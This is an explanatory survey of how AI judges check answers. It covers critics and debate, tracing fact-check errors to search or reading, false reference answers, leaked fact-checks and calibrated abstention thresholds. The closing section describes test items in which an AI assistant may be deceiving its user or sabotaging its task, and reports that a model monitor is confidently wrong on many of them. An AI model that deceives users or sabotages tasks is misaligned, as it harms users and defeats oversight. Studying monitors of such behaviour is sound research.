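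One model, the proposer, wrote a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer explained its solution and there was no critic.

The study scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. Each F1 score combines the share of those solutions that the judge identifies with how often it is right when it applies that label. Macro-F1 penalises a judge that always gives the same verdict. One judge would have been about 61% accurate if it had approved every solution, but its macro-F1 would have been only 0.38.

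The researchers also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) | Judge verified, no critic | Judge verified, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
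| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

A critic helped in the first three pairings and made no clear difference in the other two. Where it helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions by giving them something specific to test, such as an input on which a program would fail. The gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

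The critic did not help in the last two pairings, possibly because judges often summarised its opinion without testing it. In both pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, so the judge had little to gain from its opinion. Five pairings are too few to separate the two explanations.

A June 2026 update to *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) added mathematics problems. With these included, debate beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and task. In one of the five, the gpt-oss judge on mathematics, debate beat consultancy only because consultancy made the judge worse. The judge scored 0.746 with debate, 0.682 with consultancy and 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate clearly beat showing the judge the solution alone in four of the eight combinations, all with the more capable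 judges.

The update also casts doubt on how well even the better judges checked. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it labels correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably made more of its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judge's behaviour was "rubber stamping", although its prompt told it to verify the solution for itself. The transcript review had found that this judge verified almost every time, so a judge can apparently go through the steps of checking and still accept the critic's wrong conclusion.

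A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 might favour debate simply because consultancy makes judges approve more solutions. Elasky and colleagues replied with ordinary accuracy figures, which also rose in all five combinations, by 2.5 to 10.9 points. The commenter's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the study does not show how judges would cope with a debater trying to mislead them. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and nobody had to defend a wrong answer.

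The study suggests that a developer building a judge with search first test whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge opens the source to check a critic's claim, such as that the credits do not list Campbell. The study also found that a single critique worked as well as a critique followed by rebuttals, so looking up the critic's claims might be a better use of resources than extra rounds.

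## Tracing a wrong verdict back to the source, the search or the reading

A judge can have the right passage, read it correctly and still return the wrong verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues give the example of the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country's prosperity. Their system found the Wikipedia sentence that describes the holiday as honouring exactly those contributions. The judge reasoned that the sentence refuted the claim and marked it as refuting, but then gave the verdict "supported". A program that checks verdicts changed this to "not enough information" because no passage was marked as supporting.

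More searching could not have helped, because the evidence was already in the packet. But a developer who saw only the final verdict would probably blame the search and do more of it.

### Where an error can enter

To find the cause of a wrong verdict, a developer needs a log of the queries, the candidate passages they returned, the evidence packet, the judge's full reply, and the verdict before and after any automatic rules were applied. The developer also needs to know which passage settles the case, so tracing works best on test questions where someone has already marked the evidence.

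| Where the error enters | What the log shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| The source is false or out of date | The judge's reasoning follows a passage in the packet, but the passage is wrong | A fan site names Campbell as the singer, and the judge accepts her |
| The search misses the passage | The passage is not among the candidates | Every query returns recipes that use half-and-half cream |
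| Selection drops the passage | The passage is among the candidates but not in the packet | TV Guide's reply comes ninth, and the packet holds eight passages |
| The judge misreads the passage | The passage is in the packet, but the judge's own verdict is wrong | The judge reads that Daniels co-wrote the song and assumes that somebody else sang it |
| A later rule changes the verdict | The judge's own verdict is right, but the final one is wrong | A rule throws out the verdict because "Melanie" does not match "Melonie" |

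A false source is the hardest of these errors to spot, because every later step works as it should. A missed passage is easy to spot, but either the search failed to find it or the collection never contained it. Badshah and colleagues did not sort SAGE's errors by stage, and their category "contextual misunderstanding" covered both poor queries and poor readings.

### Errors when the evidence was easy to find

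Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims through the stages after the source. Of these, 100 came from FEVER, a public set of claims based on Wikipedia. Another 93 came from FEVER 2.0, whose writers tried to make the claims hard for fact-checking systems, and the other 100 came from AVeriTeC, which contains real-world claims. Each claim has a reference label of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and AVeriTeC adds a fourth label for conflicting evidence. The judge was a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which is small by current standards.

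The researchers first deliberately made searching easy. They built small collections from the evidence the datasets' annotators marked: 46 passages for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten question-and-answer notes for each AVeriTeC claim. A search returned up to 40 candidates, so it was unlikely to miss the relevant evidence. One search that combined keywords and embeddings put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any evidence.

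The system still got 78 claims wrong, and 62 of those had evidence. In two of the 62, selection had dropped part of the evidence, and in four, the judge's reply was unusable. In the other 56, the packet was complete but the final verdict was wrong.

The most common mistake was answering "not enough information" when the reference label was "supported" or "refuted". This happened 34 times, and in 33 of these cases the packet contained the complete evidence. The judge abstained in 15 of the 33. In the other 18, it gave a definite verdict, but a rule changed it to "not enough information".

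Letting the model search again, write questions first or choose its own searches brought no clear gain, since there was almost nothing left to find, and it took two to seven times as many model calls. The method that works through questions in order scored 14 to 23 percentage points lower, partly because a single unusable intermediate reply made the whole check count as a failure.

### Rules that overturned correct verdicts

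The rules are meant to stop the system from asserting something without a supporting passage. One requires the judge to have marked at least one passage as agreeing with its verdict, and this rule caught the Labor Day contradiction. Others check that the evidence covers the whole claim and that the judge has dealt with conflicting passages. A fourth applies when a claim seems to report what somebody said, and uses a second model call to check that the sources establish the speaker, the statement and the time. A verdict that fails any of these checks becomes "not enough information".

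Across the 293 claims, the rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten changes removed a correct verdict, five corrected a wrong one, and nine replaced one wrong verdict with another. The check on reported statements did the most harm, because seven of the ten verdicts it overturned were correct. A crude list of reporting words triggers this check. The word "declared" triggered it for a claim about the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County, and the check overturned a sound refutation. It also treated "states" as a verb in a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states".

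On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. A judge that answered "refuted" every time would have got 66 right.

Five of the 18 overturned verdicts followed the Labor Day pattern, in which the judge's reasoning and its marks on the passages were right and only the verdict field was wrong. The rule detected the contradiction but could only abstain. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that taking the verdict from the passage marks would have fixed all five.

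The judge's own abstentions are less clearly mistakes. It often rejected an inference that the annotators had accepted. For example, one passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, but the judge did not accept this as refuting the claim that the film is horror. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news site, and the judge's stated objection was that nothing in the packet addressed the event itself. The researchers used Claude to sort the abstentions into these groups and did not have people validate the sorting. The split between 15 abstentions and 18 overturned verdicts is more reliable because it comes directly from the saved replies.

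A larger judge may not solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten judges from eight model families identical packets for each claim. Of the 215 claims with a definite label, the systems returned "not enough information" on 17 to 82, depending on the judge. The small Qwen model had the fewest, 17, and the 122-billion-parameter version had 28. Most of these verdicts came from the judges rather than the rules. But the researchers did not check whether these packets were complete, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

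Judges other than the small model also made the kind of contradiction seen in the Labor Day case. Eight of the ten judges gave at least one verdict that contradicted all their confident passage marks. There were 27 such verdicts, and in 19 of them the marks pointed to the correct label.

### The same claims with full collections

The researchers then replaced the small collections with 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and 72,768 archived web documents for the AVeriTeC claims. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts with the small collections, then the full ones.

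| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 81 → 62 | 74 → 57 | 65 → 36 | about 1 |
| Search again if a fact is missing | 81 → 65 | 69 → 56 | 65 → 34 | 2 to 3 |
| Write questions first | 81 → 63 | 70 → 57 | 64 → 37 | 4 to 5 |
| Agent chooses its searches | 80 → 66 | 67 → 52 | 65 → 42 | 4 to 11 |

Accuracy with one search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no procedure recovered more than a small part of the loss. The agent scored higher on two of the datasets, but the differences are within the uncertainty of samples this small. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and one search scored 55.7%, although the agent made nearly nine times as many model calls. On FEVER, the agent found the complete evidence for 48 claims but kept it in the packet for only 43, while one search supplied the complete evidence for 54.

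Small differences also mean little here because the judge's verdicts can change even when the request does not. When the researchers repeated the single search with the full collections, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts changed. They later ran the comparison with one copy of the model loaded throughout, which greatly reduced this variation. Searching again for a missing fact then gained between one and four points, and the other two procedures still showed no clear gain.

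The logs show where the evidence went missing in the cases that one search got wrong:

| First gap in the log | Small collections | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Found but dropped from the packet | 2 | 3 |
| Unusable reply | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence but wrong verdict | 56 | 20 |

The two columns are not fully comparable. For AVeriTeC, the small collections held annotators' notes, while the full ones held web pages. The researchers could check only whether a passage from each cited page was retrieved, not whether it was the relevant passage. A gap in the log is not always the cause of the error, since the packet may contain other sufficient evidence.

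Nearly all of the loss on Wikipedia came from claims whose reference label was "not enough information". One search got 49 of these 65 claims right with the small collections and only 14 with the full ones. The small collections often had nothing on the subject, which made abstaining easy. With all of Wikipedia available, the search could find related pages, and 48 of the 65 claims ended with a definite verdict. The researchers did not check whether the passages justified those verdicts, but the result suggests that finding more text can also lead a judge to give a verdict when it should abstain.

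### Working out which stage to fix

A simple formula shows whether better searching or better reading would help more:

accuracy = *c·a* + (1 − *c*)·*b*

Suppose *c* is the share of packets with complete evidence, *a* is the judge's accuracy on those packets, and *b* is its accuracy on the rest. Overall accuracy is then *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*. If *c* = 0.9, *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.4, this is 0.765 + 0.04, or 80.5%. Perfect retrieval would raise overall accuracy to 85%. Improving the judge's reading so that *a* = 0.95, with retrieval unchanged, would raise it to 89.5%.

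When retrieval is poor, the order reverses, and improving retrieval helps more than improving reading. If *c* is only 0.3, accuracy starts at 53.5%. Perfect retrieval would still raise it to 85%, while the same improvement in reading as before would add only three points.

The formula assumes that *a* and *b* stay the same when retrieval improves, but they may change, because claims whose evidence is hard to find may also be hard to judge. A developer should also measure *b* rather than assume it is low. On the 128 Wikipedia claims with evidence, the number of complete packets fell from 127 with the small collections to 109 with the full ones, but 101 verdicts were correct both times. If accuracy on complete packets stayed at about 80%, accuracy on the incomplete ones must have been about 75%.

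A judge could score that well without the marked evidence if the packet contained other useful passages or if the judge answered from memory. The second possibility matters for tracing errors, because a judge that answers from memory may also ignore a source that contradicts the remembered answer.

### Judges with a wrong reference answer

The clearest experiments on false material use reference answers, which are short and easy to alter. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions on mathematics, reasoning and finance. Analysts marked which answers were correct, and five of the models then acted as judges.

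The judges did much worse on questions they could not answer themselves. These are the kappa scores for GPT-4o when it had to pick the correct answer from a pair:

| Reference answer the judge saw | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An answer written by a person | 0.92 | 0.83 |

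Seeing its own answer seems to have helped GPT-4o when the answer was right and hurt it when the answer was wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found the same pattern with judges that answer each question before grading it. They became better at spotting wrong answers when they knew the right one, and worse at grading when they did not know it.

Krumdick and colleagues also gave the judges references that were wrong or unrelated to the question. The wrong references led the judges to reject many correct answers, but the unrelated ones did not. A slightly wrong reference could therefore do more harm than an unrelated one or none at all, presumably because the judge had no reason to disregard it.

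Kumar and colleagues found that giving the judge an unrelated source did a lot of harm, more than giving it no source. The difference may come from the task. Their judge had to flag statements that the source did not support, and an unrelated source supports almost nothing. A judge that compares two final answers can more easily detect that the reference belongs to a different question.

Established tests also contain wrong references. MT-Bench, a widely used set of test conversations, came with reference answers written by GPT-4. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning answers and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question was to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got an area of zero, and concluded that the three points lie on a line. The area is 3, and a judge that relied on the reference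 would mark that answer wrong.

The judges agreed with people about equally well whether a person wrote the reference or a model wrote it and a person checked it. Agreement depended on the reference being correct, so a developer can save work by having people check references instead of writing them.

A judge can reach a wrong verdict from a correct reference by comparing the answer with it too strictly or too loosely. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about statutes, an automated judge agreed with people on 88.3% of answers. It often marked an answer down for giving more detail than a short but correct official answer. It also passed vague answers that failed to name a body such as the Ministry of National Defense.

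### When a judge follows the source and when its memory

The judges in *No Free Labels* occasionally identified a reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied when this happens by replacing the reference answers to questions from four public datasets with false ones. Some replacements were plausible, such as another goalkeeper in place of Gianluigi Buffon, and others were random, such as Joyce John II, who was not a footballer.

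For each question, the researchers wrote one answer that matched the original reference and another that matched the false one. Judges had to mark an answer correct if it agreed with the reference they were shown. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means following the reference, even when it is false. A judge that relied only on its own correct knowledge would score zero with false references, and a judge that rejected every answer would score 50%.

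These are the results on SciQ, a set of science questions. Each cell gives accuracy with the original references and then with the false ones.

| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% → 36% | 92% → 79% |
| GPT-4o | 99% → 50% | 99% → 77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 99% → 49% | 92% → 73% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99% → 85% | 99% → 96% |
| GPT-5 | 98% → 95% | 99% → 98% |

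Most of the drop came from judges rejecting answers that matched the false reference. Lee and colleagues link this to the answers the judges would give without a reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement answer in the reference matched a judge's own mistaken answer. It was larger when the replacement was a famous person, and for long-settled facts than for facts that change quickly.

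They conclude that more capable judges are no more likely to follow the reference, and this holds for some comparisons between model sizes. But GPT-5 lost at most three points on each of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 lost far less than the standard one. Current judges may well behave more like GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen3.

Prompting was less effective. On the SciQ questions with random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. Step-by-step reasoning helped when the replacements were plausible. When the reference was absurd, reasoning seems to have given GPT-4o more opportunity to find grounds for not following it.

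A judge with search may be right to overrule an absurd reference, since its task is to reach the right verdict and its memory is sometimes better than its source. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes a judge that overruled its reference on the question "The cat in the hat boy and girl?" The dataset's question was about who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The answer under test explained that the boy and girl in the story have no names, and the judge accepted it. The researchers counted this as the judge's only error in 30 verdicts, although they found the answer hard to fault.

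A judge seems to weigh the source against how strongly it has memorized a fact, which is risky because strong memorization is a poor guide to whether the fact is still true. It helps when a page gets settled science wrong but does harm when a well-known fact has recently changed. Judges followed the source more readily on fast-changing facts, which is somewhat reassuring.

The results also suggest that judges are most vulnerable to false sources on obscure questions, which are the ones that most need a search. A judge with no memory of who sang the *Half & Half* theme has little reason to doubt a page that names Campbell. However, Lee and colleagues tested only reference answers that the judges were told to follow. A judge might be more sceptical of a web page, and testing this would require similar experiments with altered passages.

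### Several pages with the same mistake

A judge might guard against wrong pages by looking for agreement between pages, but this works only if the pages got their information separately. Suppose the singer is equally likely to be Campbell or Daniels before the search, and each page names the right one 90% of the time. One page that names Campbell makes her 90% likely to be the singer. Three pages that name her independently raise this to 99.9%, because all three would have to be wrong for the singer to be Daniels. But if two of them copied the first, the probability is still 90%, because they would have repeated its answer whether or not it was right.

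When several passages come from one source, the log looks more convincing than it should, because the passages agree, the judge cites them all, and nothing in the packet contradicts them. Deleting identical passages won't remove an article that rewords another. Shared mistakes are a better clue to a common origin. If three pages all misspell the singer's name as "Melanie", as Okayplayer does, they may well have copied it from the same place. Shared phrases and a chain of links back to one page are also clues.

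People can also plant many false pages, so agreement among unfamiliar sites is weak evidence. A judge should count the origins of a claim rather than the pages that repeat it, and give more weight to a source that had its own access to the facts, such as the programme's credits.

### Leaked fact-checks

A judge can also be right only because it found a published fact-check and copied the conclusion. This can easily happen with test sets of real-world claims, because professional fact-checkers have usually already assessed those claims. Copying is a good way to answer a user who wants to know whether a claim is true, but it makes the test too easy.

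A leak appears in a log as a passage that discusses the claim itself and calls it false or misleading. The passage often dates from after the claim first appeared. Excluding fact-checking sites and pages published after the claim removes the obvious cases, but news articles may repeat a fact-checker's conclusion without naming the source.

The evidence that comes with a dataset can also leak the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues note that the AVeriTeC annotators' answers, which filled the small collections, may state the fact-checker's conclusion in other words. This could be one reason accuracy fell further on AVeriTeC than on either Wikipedia set when web pages replaced those answers. Weak retrieval is another. For 39 claims, the full collection contained every page the annotators had cited, but a single search returned them all for only six claims. Accuracy on these 39 claims fell from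 67% to 33%.

To see how much a leak matters, a developer can remove the suspect passages from the packets and rerun the judge. A large drop in accuracy would mean that the original score depended on those passages.

### Testing a judge by changing its evidence

The same approach works for the other errors. The developer takes a set of cases with known answers, changes only the evidence, and compares the verdicts. For the theme song, the versions could look like this:

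| Evidence in the packet | Good result | What another result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Correct: TV Guide's reply | Rejects Campbell and accepts Daniels | The judge misread the passage, or a rule changed the verdict |
| Missing: the same packet without the reply | Abstains, if it can | A definite verdict came from memory, a guess or another passage |
| Irrelevant: an article about the show's cast | Abstains, as when the reply is missing | The judge treats related text as evidence |
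| False: the reply with Campbell's name in place of Daniels's | Notices a conflict with other evidence, if there is any | The judge accepts whatever the packet contains |

Each version should include both a right and a wrong answer to judge, as in the experiments of Lee and colleagues. Otherwise, a judge that rejects everything would look accurate whenever the answer was wrong. The false passages should be plausible, since judges may recognize absurd ones that a real search would never return. If the judge is given no conflicting evidence, following a plausible false passage is not necessarily a reading error, and the test instead measures how much damage a false source would do.

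Before changing anything, the developer should run the original cases twice. When Pavlíček and colleagues did this with their small collections, 20 of 293 verdicts changed although every request was identical. Without a figure like this, the developer could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the evidence.

Suppose a judge that must answer "true" or "false" gets 100 cases right when given the correct passage. When the same test is repeated, it gets 95 right, so about five verdicts changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Without the passage, it gets 70 right. Many of those verdicts did not depend on the passage, although a judge without evidence would also guess some answers correctly. With an irrelevant passage it gets 60 right, ten fewer than with no passage. With a false passage it gets 25 right, which means the passage changed most of the verdicts. The judge's developer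 would gain little from rewarding it for following its sources more closely, and more from checking the sources.

Cases about invented people and places, like those in the forum experiment, prevent the judge from using its memory. Comparing them with real cases of similar difficulty would show how much the judge relies on what it already knows. A developer should save the judge's verdict before applying the rules, because a rule that turns every doubtful verdict into "not enough information" could hide the effect of a false passage.

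This audit starts with the packet, so it does not test the search. To test the search as well, the developer can put the altered passage into the collection and run the system from the search onward. If the final verdict does not change, the developer can tell from the log whether the search missed the false passage, selection dropped it, or the judge received it but gave the same verdict.

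## Deciding when to accept a verdict, search again or hand the case to a person

A developer who has measured a judge's errors still has to decide which of its verdicts to use. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), the team behind the earlier SAGE, propose a rule for this. The judge first answers from memory, and they accept the verdict if the judge is confident. If it is not, a program searches the web and the judge decides again with the results. If the judge is still unsure, it abstains and leaves the case to a person. The experiments exclude these abstentions instead of sending them to a person.

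### Two thresholds

The judge answers "True" or "False", and before it writes the word, the model assigns a probability to each. If *p* is the probability of "True", the uncertainty score is

*U* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

The score is 0 when the model is certain either way and 1 when it is evenly split. A *p* of 0.95 or 0.05 gives 0.29, and a *p* of 0.6 gives 0.97. The calculation needs no extra model calls, but it works only when the model's probabilities are available.

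Each stage has its own threshold, because searching changes how confident the judge is. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 before searching and 0.5 after. A closed-book judge that gives Erica Campbell an 80% chance of being the *Half & Half* singer scores 0.72, so the program searches. If the judge then reads TV Guide's reply and lowers the chance to 3%, its score falls to 0.19, and the developer accepts the verdict "False". If the search misses the reply and the judge settles on 40%, its score rises to 0.97 and the judge abstains.

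The search is simpler than SAGE's. It runs once, with the question itself as the query.

A confident mistake doesn't trigger a search. When asked who voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, one judge accepted the answer Steve Carell and called it "a well-documented fact". It changed its verdict after reading search results that named Johnny Depp. Badshah and colleagues ran both stages on every case to measure them, but in normal use the judge would see those results only if its first score was above the threshold.

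### Setting the thresholds from labelled cases

The developer sets a limit on the error rate, which is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. A judge that accepts 500 of 1,000 cases and gets 80 of those 500 wrong has a coverage of 50% and an error rate of 16%.

To set the thresholds, the developer needs a calibration set, which is a sample of cases whose correct verdicts are known. The judge runs both stages on every case. For any pair of thresholds, the developer can then count how many verdicts the rule would have accepted and how many of those were wrong.

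The observed error rate could be low by luck, so the method uses a Clopper–Pearson upper bound instead. For *w* errors in *m* accepted verdicts, the bound at 95% confidence is the error rate *R* for which

P(at most *w* errors in *m* verdicts, if the true rate is *R*) = 0.05

The bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *w* + 1 and *m* − *w*, which statistical software can compute. A pair of thresholds passes if its bound is no higher than the limit, and the developer picks the passing pair that accepts the most cases.

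If the limit is 20%, a pair with 80 errors in 500 accepted verdicts passes, because the upper bound on its error rate is about 19%. With 95 errors, the observed rate is only 19%, but the bound is about 22%, so the pair fails. The pair passes with at most 84 errors. A smaller sample raises the bound. The first pair's observed rate was 16%, and the same rate in only 100 accepted verdicts would have a bound of about 23% and fail.

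In an earlier experiment, thresholds set without a bound on the error rate missed their target in more than half of runs. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) had model judges choose the better of two summaries, aiming for at least 90% agreement with people. The test was repeated 1,000 times, each time with 500 calibration cases. Setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed error rate alone met the target in 47.5% of runs, and accepting every verdict to which GPT-4 gave a probability of at least 90% met it in 42%. The paper's own method, which used a bound with 90% confidence and let cheaper judges pass hard cases to stronger ones, met the target in 90.8% of runs. Its coverage was 56%, against 58% for GPT-4 without the bound.

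### How much searching adds

Badshah and colleagues tested four small judges, with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The judges marked answers to 2,000 questions from each of four sets. The answers came from two other models or, in one case, from the judge itself. Three of the sets also appeared in the SAGE tests, and the fourth, PopQA, contains questions about people and things that are often obscure. The researchers randomly split each set in half 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing.

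These are the coverage figures for Qwen3-8B judging its own answers:

| Question set | No search, 20% limit | Search if unsure, 20% limit | Search if unsure, 10% limit | Search if unsure, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 100% | 63% | 12% |
| PopQA | 3% | 100% | 87% | 0% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 74% | 4% | 0% |
| NQ-Open | 7% | 82% | 2% | 0% |

A 20% limit is loose, since it allows one accepted verdict in five to be wrong. At a 5% limit, no judge covered more than 21% of any question set, and most covered almost nothing. This is partly because passing at 5% requires many accepted verdicts. Even a judge that makes no mistakes needs 59, and a judge with an observed error rate of 4% needs about 1,300, more than the 1,000 calibration cases available.

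Error rates, averaged over 100 splits, stayed at or below the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. But the guarantee is about how often a single calibration exceeds the limit, which an average does not show. Jung and colleagues test this more directly by reporting the share of runs that stayed within the limit.

"Error" here also means disagreement with another model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that determined which verdicts were right by comparing each answer with the reference answers. Its mistakes therefore count for or against the judge. When exact text matching replaced this model, the 14-billion-parameter judge's coverage on NQ-Open at a 15% limit fell from 56% to zero, because exact matching marks many correct answers wrong and makes the judge look less accurate.

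The retrieved evidence may have contributed less to the gain in coverage than the figures suggest. As a control, Badshah and colleagues gave the judge the second-stage instructions with no search results. On HotpotQA at the 20% limit, coverage was 5% without a second stage, 57% with the empty search and 74% with the real one. Most of the gain therefore came without any evidence, possibly because the second-stage instructions made the judge less likely to accept wrong answers. The researchers write that the controls without evidence reached at most 7%, but this is true only of the control in which the judge reviewed its own first verdict. They did not run the empty-search control on NQ-Open, so it is unclear how much of the rise from 7% to 82% there came from the evidence.

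Searching also made the judge less certain in 14% of PopQA cases and 29% of HotpotQA cases, with the other two datasets in between. The researchers attribute this to partly relevant extracts and sources that disagreed. More doubt is a reasonable response to such evidence, and the judge then abstains in many of these cases because of the second threshold.

The first stage mainly saves money. At the 20% limit, the largest judge settled 45% of TriviaQA cases without searching, and the smallest settled 9%. The published comparisons don't include the obvious alternative, a judge that searches every time.

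### What the 95% covers

The bound is valid for a pair of thresholds fixed before seeing the calibration results. But the method tries many pairs and keeps the one with the best coverage, and some of those pairs will pass by luck. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% chance of error by the number of pairs. With 1,000 calibration cases, each threshold can take 1,000 values, which makes a million pairs.

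For 500 accepted verdicts and a 20% limit, the correction has this effect:

| Pairs tried | Errors allowed | Highest observed error rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 17% |
| 400 | about 67 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 | about 54 | 11% |

The 80 errors that passed earlier would fail if the developer had tried a million pairs, because the corrected bound is about 26%.

Badshah and colleagues report that, at the 20% limit, the full correction lowers the same judge's coverage from 100% to 93% on TriviaQA, from 74% to 30% on HotpotQA and from 82% to 5% on NQ-Open. Coverage on PopQA stays at 100%. The 5% on NQ-Open is slightly below what the judge achieved with no search and no correction. They use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results, and argue that the correction is far too strict because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases. This is a fair point, and the error rates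 on the test halves support it, but the proof does not cover the uncorrected threshold that gives 82% coverage on NQ-Open.

A developer can keep the guarantee with a smaller correction by trying fewer pairs of thresholds. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, fix a short list of thresholds in advance and correct only for those. Twenty values for each of two thresholds would make 400 pairs. They also mention splitting the data further, so that the developer chooses the pair on one batch of labelled cases and tests it on a fresh batch. That test needs no correction because it covers only one pair.

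Jung and colleagues avoid the correction by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the strictest and stopping at the first failure. With two thresholds, the developer would have to choose an order for the pairs beforehand. Dong and Shinnou say they use this method in their experiments too, but their printed algorithm continues after a failure, so anyone who copied it would lose the guarantee.

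Picking the best of even a few rules for when a judge should answer can overstate how well that rule works. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) describes a panel of model judges that predicts the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Its kappa was 0.14 when it had to answer every time and 0.29 when it answered only if the vote was fairly lopsided, which happened in 49% of cases. Requiring a unanimous vote cut that share to 25% without improving agreement. The researchers warn that the best of the four rules they tried may have done well partly by chance, so they ran a separate check on held-out data.

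The 95% refers to all calibrations, including those that find no threshold that meets the limit. If a judge cannot meet the limit at any threshold, up to 5% of calibrations will still produce one by luck, and all of those will be wrong. Dong and Shinnou tested models on answering questions rather than judging. For Vicuna-13B, calibration found no threshold for a 5% limit in 86 of 100 splits of one question set. In the other 14, the model's error rate averaged 5.5%. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration on several random splits, and distrust a limit if only a few of them yield a threshold.

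### New questions and changed pages

The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the calibration cases, as if both were drawn at random from the same pool. A new judge, a new model under test or a new kind of question breaks this assumption, so the developer has to calibrate again.

The limit applies to the average across all accepted verdicts, so good results on one subject can offset bad results on another. Suppose the 500 accepted verdicts include 400 on popular culture with 40 errors and 100 on law with another 40. The pair passes with 80 errors in total, but 40% of the verdicts on law are wrong. If users later ask more about law, the overall error rate will exceed the limit even though the judge has not changed. Calibrating separately for each important subject would prevent this but would require more labelled cases.

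Web search results for the same question can change over time. Badshah and colleagues repeated their TriviaQA and HotpotQA searches after about three months. On average, 47% of the pages returned by either search for a TriviaQA question appeared in both, compared with 40% for HotpotQA. With the original thresholds and a 20% limit, the error rate fell from 16% to 15% on TriviaQA and stayed at 18% on HotpotQA, while coverage barely changed.

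This result is encouraging for developers who cannot recalibrate every week, but it covers one judge and two sets of mostly settled facts. New pages about an old film, for example, usually repeat the same information. Questions about current office-holders or prices would be a harder test because the correct answers change.

### Whether people do better on the hard cases

Handing doubtful cases to a person makes sense only if people judge them better than the AI does. DeepMind gained 1.6 percentage points on factual sentences by dividing the work between people and an AI judge. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried the same idea on a much wider range of tasks and gained 0.4 points.

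The researchers collected 1,886 items on science, reading, web research, puzzles and deception. The deception items were transcripts in which an AI assistant might be misleading its user or sabotaging its task. GPT-5-mini answered each item 20 times and stated its confidence. Three to five people also answered each item. After dropping one set that was too easy for the AI, they used 40% of the items to choose confidence thresholds and the other 952 to test them.

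The AI was right on 68.9% of the test items and the human majority on 49.9%. The best way of combining them scored 69.3%, about four more correct items than the AI alone. The researchers acknowledge that their study was far too small to detect a difference this small reliably.

People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. Routing by the AI's confidence caught very few of these items. On the deception items, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, which is no better than chance. In one deception set, which contains transcripts of agents that may be sabotaging their tasks, the AI was wrong on about 40% of transcripts while remaining highly confident.

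Confidence was of some use on 191 items chosen because the AI was unsure of them, where the right answer had the higher score about 81% of the time. Some of this may reflect differences between easy and hard question sets. But knowing that the AI is probably wrong does not help if the person is probably wrong too. On the 122 of these items in the test set, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and individuals working alone were right 28.4% of the time.

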